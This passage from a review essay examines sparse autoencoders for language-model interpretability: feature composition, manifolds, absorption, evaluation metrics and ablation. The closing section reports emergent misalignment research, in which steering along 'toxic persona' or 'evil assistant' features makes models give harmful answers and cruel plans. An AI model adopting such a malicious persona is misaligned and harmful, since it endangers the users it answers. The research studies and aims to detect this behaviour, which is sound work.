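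That test can't rule out that encoder faults during training affected which directions the dictionary contains. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every encoder builds in assumptions about the data. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. A top-k SAE uses the same number of features for every token, although some concepts need more dimensions than others. In experiments with artificial data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that broke their assumptions, and a new design that allowed for both problems recovered some of them. A larger dictionary with the same encoder would keep the same assumptions.

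The evidence for structure that a sparse sum can't express is mostly indirect. Such structure would produce the constant in Gao and colleagues' formula and the steady nonlinear error, but so would encoder faults. Curved arrangements of concepts are one possible cause, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a dictionary can approximate a curve more and more closely by adding directions, so curvature alone doesn't prove that some error must remain. The review considers the origin of the constant unresolved.

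### Catalogues and coordinates

Incompleteness is most damaging to safety by enumeration, which needs a full list of features. Even a small error is a problem, because an important concept can account for very little variance, as unit 2 does in the example. In GPT-4, the errors also wiped out an improvement in prediction that had taken 90% of the training compute, and the abilities a model gains from that extra training may be among those safety researchers most want to understand.

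Someone who treats features as coordinates can accept an error as long as its size is known. Since h = ĥ + e, researchers tracing how features affect one another through a circuit can keep e as an extra term, which leaves the model's output unchanged. They can then measure how much of an effect passes through the named features and how much through the error. The explanation may be good enough if most of the effect passes through the features, but if most passes through the error, they know they have not explained the behaviour.

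Large error terms are still a practical problem. Engels and colleagues write that these errors make circuits harder to interpret. They tried to explain the errors with the output of SAEs at earlier points in the model, but this accounted for at most about 10% of the total error. They also suggest adding a small linear component to the SAE, alongside the dictionary, to capture the dense activity that sparse features miss. This would make the reconstruction more accurate, which helps anyone who needs good coordinates, but it would not improve the catalogue, because the activity it captured would still have no labels.

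## Whether features capture combinations, relations and curved structure

An SAE can reconstruct an activation vector well and still divide it into the wrong parts. Localists claim that whole objects have their own units. SAE training can produce such units even when the network represents objects by combining simpler properties.

### Nine coloured shapes or six parts

Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes by combining a colour with a shape. With three colours and three shapes, six directions are enough to describe all nine coloured shapes. A large enough SAE might instead learn nine *composed features*, one for each combination.

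The λ penalty favours using a single feature for a combination for the same reason that it merges "dog" into "labrador". If red is (1, 0) and circle is (0, 1), the penalty for a red circle is 2λ with two features but only about 1.41λ with a single "red circle" feature pointing halfway between them. Lowering the penalty this way takes more features than in the "labrador" case, because any colour can occur with any shape and each pair needs its own feature.

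*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses a smaller case with two colours and two shapes. A dictionary of separate colours and shapes and a dictionary of colour-shape combinations both need four features, but the combination dictionary has one active feature per object instead of two. The essay argues that adjusting the sparsity penalty would probably not help, because the combinations are the sparser description at any setting.

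Dictionary size and variation in strength both work against composed features. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures make 1,000 combinations but only 30 parts, and an SAE that uses 1,000 features for the combinations has fewer left for everything else. If strength varies, so that a faintly circular red thing has the vector (1, 0.5), the "red circle" feature alone leaves a squared error of at least 0.125. Adding the "red" feature removes the error, and the two activations then total 0.71 + 0.5 = 1.21, less than the 1.5 needed using "red" and "circle". A dictionary trained with the λ penalty could therefore benefit from having "red circle" alongside the parts.

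*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports a direct test on artificial data with two features called x and two called y, combined in x-y pairs. In one version the paired features had the same strength, and in another their strengths varied separately. The SAEs learned composed features, although the researchers had built the data from the individual x and y features.

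A reader objected that the researchers had chosen the original directions arbitrarily. The plane that contains one x and one y has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular directions, and the SAE's training data do not show which pair the researchers had in mind. This is right for a single combination. Across all the combinations, the data do contain evidence of the parts, because red circle minus blue circle gives the same vector as red square minus blue square. Four unrelated objects would match like this only by coincidence. However, this evidence does not determine the exact directions, because adding a fixed vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape would leave the activation vector of every coloured shape unchanged.

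The best evidence of composed features in real language models comes from the meta-SAE that broke GPT-2's Einstein feature down into science, fame and other general properties. Neither that experiment nor the artificial one shows whether a model's later layers use the combined feature or its parts.

### A network that draws giraffes

On a forum, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq explained this problem using an imaginary network that draws animals on request. The first thirty layers process the request and produce fifty numbers for traits such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers. Bushnaq would expect an SAE trained on the drawing layers to find features such as "giraffe" and "elephant", and one with a larger dictionary to add features such as "fat giraffe".

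The drawing layers only turn fifty numbers into shapes, though someone who read this dictionary might conclude that they store a long list of animals in a small space. If a researcher set the numbers to describe a unicorn, the network would draw one even if its training data included no unicorns, which a stored list of animals could not do.

The giraffe feature corresponds to something real, because the same settings of the fifty numbers recur whenever users ask for giraffes. But the pattern is in the data, and the drawing layers do not treat it as a unit. The Apollo essay calls such patterns features of the activations and distinguishes them from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. In its simplest example, a model receives two numbers, x and y, which always lie on a complicated curve in the data. A researcher who studied the model's activations would find the curve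 and might think it important, but the model treats x and y as unrelated and does not use the curve.

A defender of SAEs can reply that a language model, unlike the drawing network, handles thousands of subjects but only a few at a time, and the dictionary has limited room to cover them all. An SAE may then learn fifty animal features that are active together rather than a thousand that are active one at a time. Training to predict text also leads a model to learn many of the patterns in its data, so the structure of the data and the structure of the model should often match. These points make the giraffe problem less likely to affect the whole dictionary, but they don't help a researcher decide whether a particular feature is like the giraffe or like one of the fifty numbers.

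A model can also use both a combination and its parts. In another of Bushnaq's examples, a language model represents 1,000 animals within a space of fifty attributes, so the direction for elephants is a weighted sum of attribute directions. Some circuits respond to the elephant direction and look up facts about elephants. Others respond to the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies. The active animal features add up to the activation vector a, and so do the active attribute features, so a dictionary that used both at full strength would return 2a. Halving every activation would correct the total, but a circuit that reads only the elephant direction would then seem to get half its input from the elephant feature and half from dozens of attributes.

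Other forum users objected that a model has no separate concept of an elephant if it represents an elephant only as a sum of attributes. Bushnaq answered that the elephant direction is still special if some circuits respond to it in particular. If he is right, each circuit can have its own natural set of parts, and no single dictionary will make every circuit look simple. Researchers can use an animal dictionary for one circuit and an attribute dictionary for another if they treat features as coordinates, but not if they expect one fixed inventory.

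### Who did what to whom

A dictionary of parts, with separate features for properties such as color and shape, can fail to record which properties belong together. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this difficulty the *binding problem*. Suppose one activation vector represents a red square and a blue circle. The active features are red, blue, square and circle, but a red circle and a blue square would activate the same four. Composed features, such as one for "red square", would distinguish the two scenes.

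Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, argue that finding a network's features gives an incomplete account of it without an explanation of how the network combines them to represent relations. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words. In a language model, each word has its own token, whose position helps to show the word's role. But to predict how the story continues, the model may need to represent the whole event in the activation vector of a later token. If that vector were just the sum of the vectors for "dog", "man" and "biting", it would not record who bit whom.

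Wattenberg and Viégas survey ways a network could record who does what to whom. One is to transform each participant's direction with a table of weights that depends on that participant's role. For example, suppose "dog" is (1, 0) and "man" is (0, 1), and the network copies whoever bites into units 1 and 2 and whoever gets bitten into units 3 and 4.

| Sentence | Plain sum of the participants | Sum with roles |
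|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| The man bit the dog | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

An SAE trained on the four-unit vectors could learn one feature for a dog that bites and another for a dog that gets bitten, which would be enough to distinguish the sentences. But the two features' directions are at right angles, so nothing in the dictionary connects them. A researcher might think they are unrelated or that they came from feature splitting. The rule that turns one into the other is in the network's weights, and no dictionary entry represents it.

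Role features are not enough when a sentence describes two events. In "Ann thanked Bob and Carl blamed Dana", they would mark Ann and Carl as the people acting, Bob and Dana as the people acted on, and thanking and blaming as the actions. They would not show whether Ann thanked Bob or Dana. A feature for each complete event would remove the ambiguity, but 1,000 people and 100 actions would require about 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 million features. Bowers faced the same choice with neurons, and conceded that the brain builds whole propositions from several local representations.

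None of this shows that SAEs lose relations. If the reconstruction is accurate, the rebuilt vector still contains whatever information the original had about who bit whom, but it may not be possible to read that information from a list of labels. Wattenberg and Viégas leave the question of which mechanisms networks use to future experiments, so this part of the criticism doesn't establish how large the gap is.

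### Days of the week in a circle

Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025, first released in 2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions *irreducible* if it can't be broken down into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

A feature described by two numbers may really be two features. This is true if the numbers are the latitude and longitude of places scattered evenly over a map, because knowing one doesn't help predict the other. It is also true if one number measures how angry a text is, the other measures how technical it is, and no text has both above zero. Those two features only share a plane. Points on a circle fit neither description. A point at the far right must be halfway up, so the horizontal position limits the vertical one, and at most points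 both numbers differ from zero. *Feature manifolds*, an introduction to the subject, reports that the researchers turned the two criteria into a separability index and a mixture index that they could compute from activations.

Researchers used SAEs to find candidate multidimensional features by grouping SAE features with similar directions. In the open language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some groups formed circles, including one for the days of the week and one for the months of the year.

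A circle suits calendar arithmetic because it has no end. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each following day is about 51 degrees further round, adding two days means turning by about 103 degrees. The same turn takes Monday to Wednesday and Sunday to Tuesday, so the end of the week needs no special rule. Engels and colleagues gave models questions of this kind and changed the models' activity on the circle. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, another open model, the results supported the view that the models use the circle to work out the answer. This is the kind of evidence needed in the animal-drawing example, because it concerns what the model does with the structure.

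The result counts against the idea that each concept has a single direction, but not against every linear hypothesis. Engels and colleagues call these features linear in a broader sense, because each occupies a small flat region of the activation space, such as a plane, and combines with other features by vector addition.

In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Jake Mendel finds it more striking that the days of the week lie in order around a circle than that they have similar directions or share a plane. Superposition explains how a layer can represent more concepts than it has units, but not why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. A dictionary with seven day features contains this order in the weights of its seven directions, but Mendel argues that giving someone those weights is no more of an explanation than giving them the model's weights.

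### How SAEs cover a curve

A circle is a simple example of a *manifold*, a smooth line or surface that may be curved. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for others in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote template sentences that varied mainly in one thing, such as temperature, age, colour or year, and plotted the activation vectors. The points formed smooth curves and surfaces on which neighbouring points had similar meanings. Because the templates held most other things constant, the plots show that such shapes exist but not how much of the model's activity they account for. The researchers describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope.

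They also moved activation vectors gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses these regions. It is weaker evidence for the curve itself, because a straight path and a curved one are almost the same between two neighbouring days.

An SAE can rebuild the circle of days in at least two ways. It could use three directions 120 degrees apart, like those for Arabic script, DNA and base64 in the earlier example. Or it could learn seven directions, each pointing at one day.

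Or it could learn seven directions, each pointing at one day.

| Day | Position on the circle | Three shared features | Seven day features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | only "Monday", at 1 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0.34, 1.13, 0 | only "Wednesday", at 1 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0, 1.15, 0.65 | only "Thursday", at 1 |

The three features form a population code, because the second is almost equally active on Wednesday and Thursday and an observer has to check the others to know the day. With seven, each feature has a readable meaning, but the list no longer shows that the days form a circle. The λ penalty favours the seven, since the penalty for Wednesday is 1.47λ with the shared features and only λ with its own. Sparsity thus pushes an SAE towards a localist description of the circle of days for the same reason that it favours "red circle".

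Bhalla and colleagues call the first arrangement *capture*, because a small, fixed group of features rebuilds every point on the manifold. They call the second *shattering*. In a third arrangement, *dilution*, many overlapping features share the manifold and no small group accounts for it. The team trained top-k SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. Capture worked best when about four features could be active at once. Fewer led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

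For Llama, researchers trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they picked the most useful features one by one and measured how much of the manifold the chosen features could reconstruct. Reconstruction levelled off only after they had picked many more features than the manifold had dimensions, which indicates dilution.

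Individual features often responded to one stretch of a manifold, strongly in the middle and more weakly towards the edges. Neuroscientists call this response profile a *tuning curve* and find similar ones in neurons that jointly represent a quantity such as the direction of a movement. The features for years were a partial exception. Most of the SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. A year such as 1987 is then a combination of "ends in 7" and "1980s". This is closer to a dictionary of parts than to one unit for each whole year, so SAEs do not always learn composed features, despite the pressure towards them.

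An SAE may divide a curve into a different number of pieces than the model does. The Apollo essay describes a hypothetical model that treats a curve as 100 directions, packed closely where precision matters, while an SAE covers it with 500 features spaced differently. Each of the 500 might look sensible to someone reading the passages that activate it most strongly. The essay also reports that SAEs trained on the input to GPT-2's first layer do this with a real curve that encodes a token's position in the text.

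An SAE can also use so many features on curved structure that too few remain for rarer concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how an SAE divides its features between concepts that differ in frequency and shape. In one regime of the model, the SAE learns far fewer concepts than it has features, because it keeps using additional features to represent common manifolds more finely.

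A rough calculation shows how a sparse autoencoder can use many features on one curved structure before it learns a rare concept. Suppose a circle of radius 1 is present on 1% of tokens and is covered by n evenly spaced features, with one feature reconstructing each point. The average squared error on those tokens is then about π² ÷ 3n², or 3.3% of the squared radius for ten features and 0.8% for twenty. Averaged over all tokens, one more feature reduces the error by about 0.066 ÷ n³. A feature for a separate concept of strength 1 that occurs once in a million tokens reduces it by 0.000001. Adding features to the circle therefore reduces the error more until it has about 40. For surfaces with more dimensions, the benefit of each extra feature falls more slowly, so they can take up many more features.

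Curvature may also affect how reconstruction error changes with dictionary size. The error varies sharply from layer to layer, and formulas fitted to one layer do not explain this variation. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) attributes it to differences in the curvature and dimension of the activations, and argues that no sparse dictionary can match all layers equally well. If so, this geometry would be one source of the error that larger dictionaries are slow to remove.

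### What each type of SAE assumes

Different SAE designs can also pick out different shapes. Hindupur and colleagues showed that every encoder has built-in assumptions about those shapes, and temperature easily illustrates two of them.

Suppose a network represents temperature along a straight line, with cold at −1, lukewarm at 0 and hot at 1. A ReLU feature has a flat boundary, which on a line is a single point. The feature can be active for everything above −0.5 or everything below 0.5, but it can't separate lukewarm from both cold and hot. If the line is bent so that cold is at (−1, 0), lukewarm at (0, 1) and hot at (1, 0), a feature that is active when the second number exceeds 0.5 separates lukewarm from both. So even when a network represents temperature, whether an SAE can have a "lukewarm" feature depends on how the network arranges the temperatures.

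A top-k SAE keeps only the k features that score highest on each activation vector. If we ignore the encoder's bias terms, doubling the vector's length doubles every score, so the SAE keeps the same k features. The vector's direction alone therefore determines which features are active. The SAE cannot give "warm" and "scorching" different features if one is a longer vector in the same direction, although it can record the difference in the strength of the feature they share.

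Bhalla and colleagues showed these differences for the days of the week. They sampled points from the three-dimensional space around the circle, ran them through each SAE, and coloured each point by its most active feature. The top-k SAEs divided the space into regions by angle, while those with the λ penalty divided it with flat boundaries. The model and its activations were the same throughout, so the boundaries between the days depended partly on the researchers' choice of SAE.

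Two top-k SAEs may therefore agree about where to divide a curve only because both divide everything by angle.

### Reading features in groups

Defenders of SAEs can reply that nobody has to read features one at a time. Bhalla and colleagues point out that if an SAE rebuilds the activation vectors accurately, it must preserve their geometry, so the remaining task is to find which features belong together. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, a plain-language account of the same research from the company where most of the team works, compares the features to the blind men in the fable, who each touch one part of an elephant and could describe the whole animal only together.

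Grouping features by the similarity of their directions is the obvious method, and it found the circles of days and months. But it can miss groups. Features that capture a plane compactly may be at right angles to each other, and features for distant stretches of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features are active together. They fitted a model that physicists use for magnets, the Ising model, which assigns every pattern of active and inactive features a probability

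p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ b_i s_i)

Here s_i is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not. The constant b_i accounts for how often feature i is active. After allowing for the other features, the coupling J_ij is positive if features i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that the two features belong to the same group. For example, the features for Monday and Tuesday should have a strong negative coupling, because a token that refers to one day seldom refers to another.

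In a small test with three features each for days, colours and temperature, these couplings clearly recovered the three groups. A simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is also did so, but the similarity of directions and the ordinary correlation of activations did not. Applied to a whole dictionary, the couplings recovered known groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and led the researchers to a structure they had not known about, which encodes how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

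SAEs can therefore describe curved structure, and researchers can sometimes find it without knowing what to look for. But Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping a workaround, because many features contribute to several structures, which blurs the signal. They want new methods whose basic units are geometric objects.

The reply also gives up much of what made single features attractive. If the group carries the meaning, the passages that most activate one of its features show only a fragment of the concept, and a label based on them may be accurate but misleading. Researchers who hoped to check every feature for danger would have to check groups too, and a dictionary of 10,000 features has about 50 million possible pairs and 167 billion sets of three. Methods such as the Ising model narrow the search, but if they miss a group, correct labels for its individual features will not reveal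 it.

Knowing which features belong to a group also doesn't show how they are arranged. To learn that seven features form a circle, a researcher still has to plot their directions or test how the model moves between them. Grouping is even less informative about relations, because a group that contains "dog", "man" and "biting" is still an unordered list, which doesn't show who is biting whom.

These concessions are serious for anyone who treats features as the network's own concepts. When a network represents the days of the week as a circle, a feature is either a narrow detector that leaves out their order or one member of a population code that an observer has to read as a whole. The concessions matter little to someone who treats features as coordinates, because nobody expects a single coordinate to identify a place on a map.

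## Whether a single feature has a fixed meaning and its own effect

When the features for the seven days of the week form a circle, reading them one at a time is a poor way to understand how the model represents the week. But researchers still label and change most features individually. That practice relies on the last two localist claims, that one feature shows whether its concept is present and that the feature's own activity affects what the model does. Both claims can be tested on individual features.

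### How researchers score a description

Language models write descriptions of features and then test them by predicting each feature's activity from its description, as Claude did for Bricken and colleagues. Thomas Heap and colleagues describe three versions of this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In *simulation*, the model estimates how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. In *detection*, the model picks out the passages that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Heap and colleagues mostly used fuzzing because simulation takes a lot of computation.

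A feature can pass such tests and still miss most cases of its concept. Suppose a feature is active on one in ten mentions of watermelons and on nothing else. A detection test might mix 50 passages that activate it with 50 random ones. All of the first 50 mention watermelons, and probably none of the random ones do, because such mentions are rare in ordinary text. The description "watermelons" would then get a perfect score. That score shows that the concept is present when the feature is active, but not how often the feature misses the concept.

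### Feature absorption

SAE features tend to have gaps of this kind, partly because of feature absorption, in which a narrower feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

They first produced it with artificial data. They trained an SAE with four units on sums of four true features, whose directions were at right angles to one another. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made feature 1, present in 5% of the data, occur only together with feature 0, present in 25%. The SAE's unit for feature 0 did not activate when feature 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases of feature 0. The unit for feature 1 learned a direction that combined both features, so the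 SAE could reconstruct their sum perfectly with one active unit instead of two.

In language models, Chanin and colleagues studied the first letters of words. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short". Feature 1085 responded to "short" in its various spellings.

The researchers compared both features with the direction that a linear probe had learned for words starting with S. Feature 1085's cosine similarity with this direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But on "short" it was about five times as active as feature 6510 normally was, so it supplied about as much of the S direction as feature 6510 normally did. When the researchers prompted Gemma for a word's first letter, switching off feature 1085 weakened Gemma's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other feature.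 The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the S component from feature 1085's direction.

In this dictionary, checking whether a word starts with S requires looking at the "short" feature as well as the general "starts with S" feature. If the general feature is inactive, that is weak evidence that the word doesn't start with S. Similarly, some neurons in Thomas and French's main experiment responded only to trees but not to every tree, so their inactivity was weak evidence that no tree was present. The label "short" is also incomplete, because it omits the spelling information that the feature carries.

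Changing the dictionary size or the number of active features did not solve the problem. SAEs with few active features tended to have first-letter features that were precise but missed many words, while those with many active features tended to miss fewer words but were less precise. None did as well as a linear probe. First letters favour absorption because a word like "short" always starts with S, and the effect may be weaker where one concept does not always imply the other. But Chanin and colleagues point out that anyone monitoring a model for bias or deception needs a feature that catches every case.

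### New texts of the same kind

Absorption is only one reason a feature may fail to activate. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate on relevant text, whatever the reason. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, asked it to write ten new ones of the same kind, and counted how many of these activated the feature. They did not give the model a written description of the feature, because descriptions are sometimes too general and a feature should not score lower for failing to activate on text that fits only a vague description.

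They sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B and could test 2,061 of them. Of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, only 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 were active on no more than a fifth. Unsuitable texts did not cause these failures. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples.

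A well-described feature is therefore usually a fair guide to new text, at least among the features that Tian and colleagues could test. They excluded the 79% of the dictionary's features that were too rare or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. The excluded features may depend more on context. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew in all seven SAE designs they compared, so enlarging a dictionary to capture more concepts may make individual features less reliable.

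### The most active features

Average scores can also mislead because some features account for much more of the activity than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured each feature's *dominance*, its average share of the total activation on a token, and tested whether dominant features were easier or harder to describe.

Zhang and Wang thought yes-or-no tests were too easy. Suppose a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on one token in 10,000. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so the description "Socrates" gets a perfect score by predicting no activity everywhere, even though it leaves out Los Angeles. They chose three passages on which a feature had low, medium and high activation, and asked a language model to rank them using the description. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. In a check with 80 artificial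 features, the right description always scored higher on the ranking test than one that swapped medium and high activation, while on yes-or-no tests it did so for at most 22 features.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the language model ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The difference persisted when Zhang and Wang compared features that were active equally often. They conclude that the features that contribute most to the model's computation are less monosemantic. Their results support a weaker claim, because the gap is only 2.3 percentage points and two of the seven designs did not show it. Dominance also measures a feature's share of the SAE's activity, not its effect on the model, and some strong activity in language models has little effect on the next token.

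Zhang and Wang's evidence on redundancy is more troubling for anyone who wants to interpret features one at a time. They counted two features as near-duplicates if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The most dominant quarter of features had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates per feature as the average. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" (316 tokens) and another on possessives such as "whose" (57 tokens). Both were active on the same token only seven times, yet their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activity in 18 prompts, the two had almost the same effect on its output.

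They call this *feature sharding*. A person who read the passages that activate these two features would label them differently, because the passages show when a feature is active but not what its direction does afterwards. In a broader sample of near-duplicates, 21.5% of pairs were active in mostly different places. Zhang and Wang report directly testing the effects of only one pair, so it is uncertain how many of the others have interchangeable effects.

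### Descriptions of random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether a description that predicts a feature's activity well shows that the model has learned the concept. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the learned weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In other versions, they kept only the trained vectors for individual tokens, or used the model's weights from before training. They trained SAEs on each version and scored the descriptions of 100 features from each SAE.

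In the largest model, the scores for the random versions were close to those for the trained one. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, which fits what Bricken and colleagues found when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's usual vector in a trained model with fresh noise, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores fell nearly to chance.

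A random network can have describable features because it still processes the same word consistently. Text is also sparse, since most words are rare, and random weights may largely preserve that structure. An SAE can then find a feature for a single word, and a description like "the word *serendipitous*" easily scores well. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as more abstract features would. The usual scores do not account for this difference.

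Heap and colleagues' result shows that a feature's readable meaning is weak evidence of anything the network has learned. The features can still have readable meanings, since one that responds to a single word is readable. Heap and colleagues also do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Checking whether features reappear in other training runs is a better control, because the features of a random GPT-2 mostly failed to reappear, even when their descriptions scored well.

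### Dictionaries of random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained the directions and the thresholds. In a third, they let the directions change during training but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or above.

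They compared these versions with fully trained SAEs on several tests. One used the single best feature to classify text, for example by topic or language. Another tested whether changing features could edit one fact without altering related ones, for example making the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. An edit that did nothing would score 0.5, because it would preserve all the other facts but never change the target.

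The table shows the results for one SAE design in the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Classification with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Guessing, or an edit that does nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

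Feature descriptions scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for an SAE whose directions were kept near random values. With a random encoder, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

That conclusion is sound, but their claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. In 30 comparisons across two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at classification in 21 and at editing in 20. Editing with completely random directions was barely better than not editing. At a later layer of Gemma, every SAE, including the trained one, scored about 0.5 on editing, so the test was uninformative there.

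The most successful baseline is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value is 0.8 times that value plus 0.6 times a direction at right angles to it, which the SAE is free to learn. Each feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real concept, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have one of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum similarity of 0.95 to the starting value, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a concept, and the editing score fell to 0.68. These results show that features don't need accurate directions to do well on the tests, but they don't show that learning directions from data is unnecessary.

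Even the versions with fixed decoder directions learned something, because their encoders could still adapt to the text. An encoder can make a feature respond to one theme regardless of the direction the decoder adds. As with the sharded features, a description score measures only what activates a feature, which is separate from what the feature does.

Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs. In another experiment, they examined the features themselves, using artificial data built from 3,200 known features that varied widely in frequency. Four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The top-k design recovered 43%. If the same is true of language models, labels for common concepts deserve more trust than labels for rare ones.

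### What ablation and steering can establish

Researchers have to change a feature to find out what it does. *Ablation* sets the feature's activation to zero, which subtracts z_i d_i from the activation vector. *Steering* usually adds a chosen multiple of d_i, whether or not the feature was active. Ablation therefore tests what the feature ordinarily contributes, while steering tests what the model does with more of that direction than usual.

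Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, separate three kinds of question, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. The weakest is whether some activity is correlated with refusal. A stronger one is whether changing the activity changes how often the model refuses. The strongest is whether, for a particular request that the model answered, a different activation would have made it refuse. Researchers can answer the first with a good description score. They can usually answer the second with ablation and steering, for the prompts and strengths of change they tried. These experiments don't show that the feature is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the result will hold for new ways of tricking the model.

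Ablating features one at a time can understate or overstate their importance. Suppose a later unit becomes active when its input exceeds 1, and features A and B each contribute 1.2. Removing either leaves 1.2, so each seems irrelevant, although removing both would turn the unit off. If A and B each contribute 0.6 instead, removing either turns the unit off, so each seems to be the cause, although neither would be enough by itself. Near-duplicate features resemble the first case if they are active on the same token. When only one of them is active, ablating it shows an effect in that context but misses the other contexts in which its near-duplicate has the same effect.

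Absorption causes a related error. Ablating the "starts with S" feature on the word "short" changes nothing, because the feature is already inactive there. Someone who tested only that feature could conclude that Gemma does not use the first letter of "short", although it gets that information from the absorbing feature.

The effect of ablating a feature also may not belong to the feature itself. Unlike a neuron, which is a physical part of the brain, a feature is a unit of the SAE, and the language model runs without the SAE. When ablation changes the model's output, researchers have shown that the model uses the vector they removed, but another dictionary might divide the same vector among several features.

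### Switching off stable and unstable features

Removing some features from a running model has a much larger effect than removing others. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from GPT-2 and, separately, four times as many unstable features, which reappear in almost no other training run. Removing the stable features harmed the model's predictions much more. Stable features activate more often, but this cannot explain the difference, because at the two groups' average frequencies, removing the unstable features eliminated about 1.6 times as many activations.

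The comparison controls for how often features are active but not fully for how strongly they activate. Stable features were more likely to have very high activations, so removing one could take away more of the activation vector. The experiment also removed features in groups, so although it is good evidence that stable features together carry most of what GPT-2 uses from the dictionary, it does not show that any one of them has its own effect.

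### A feature for a malicious assistant

The best evidence that a single feature can have its own effect comes from research on *emergent misalignment*. A language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as subtly harmful medical advice, can start to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features that could explain this in GPT-4o. One feature responded to what they called a "toxic persona". Steering GPT-4o along this feature's direction made its answers more harmful, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction made their answers less harmful.

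Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach in four open models. They trained each model on bad or good medical, legal or security advice and noted which features became more or less active after the bad advice. From these they chose about 30 per model whose descriptions, such as sarcasm, deception or requests for an "uncensored" assistant, suggested a link to misalignment. They then steered well-behaved models with one feature at a time and asked them eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Another language model judged which answers were harmful and coherent.

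The clearest result came from a feature in Gemma 3 27B that activates on attempts to turn the assistant "evil". Steering with it made 62% of the answers harmful, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. The output included cruel plans and statements that the model was a harmful assistant, so the effect matched the feature's label.

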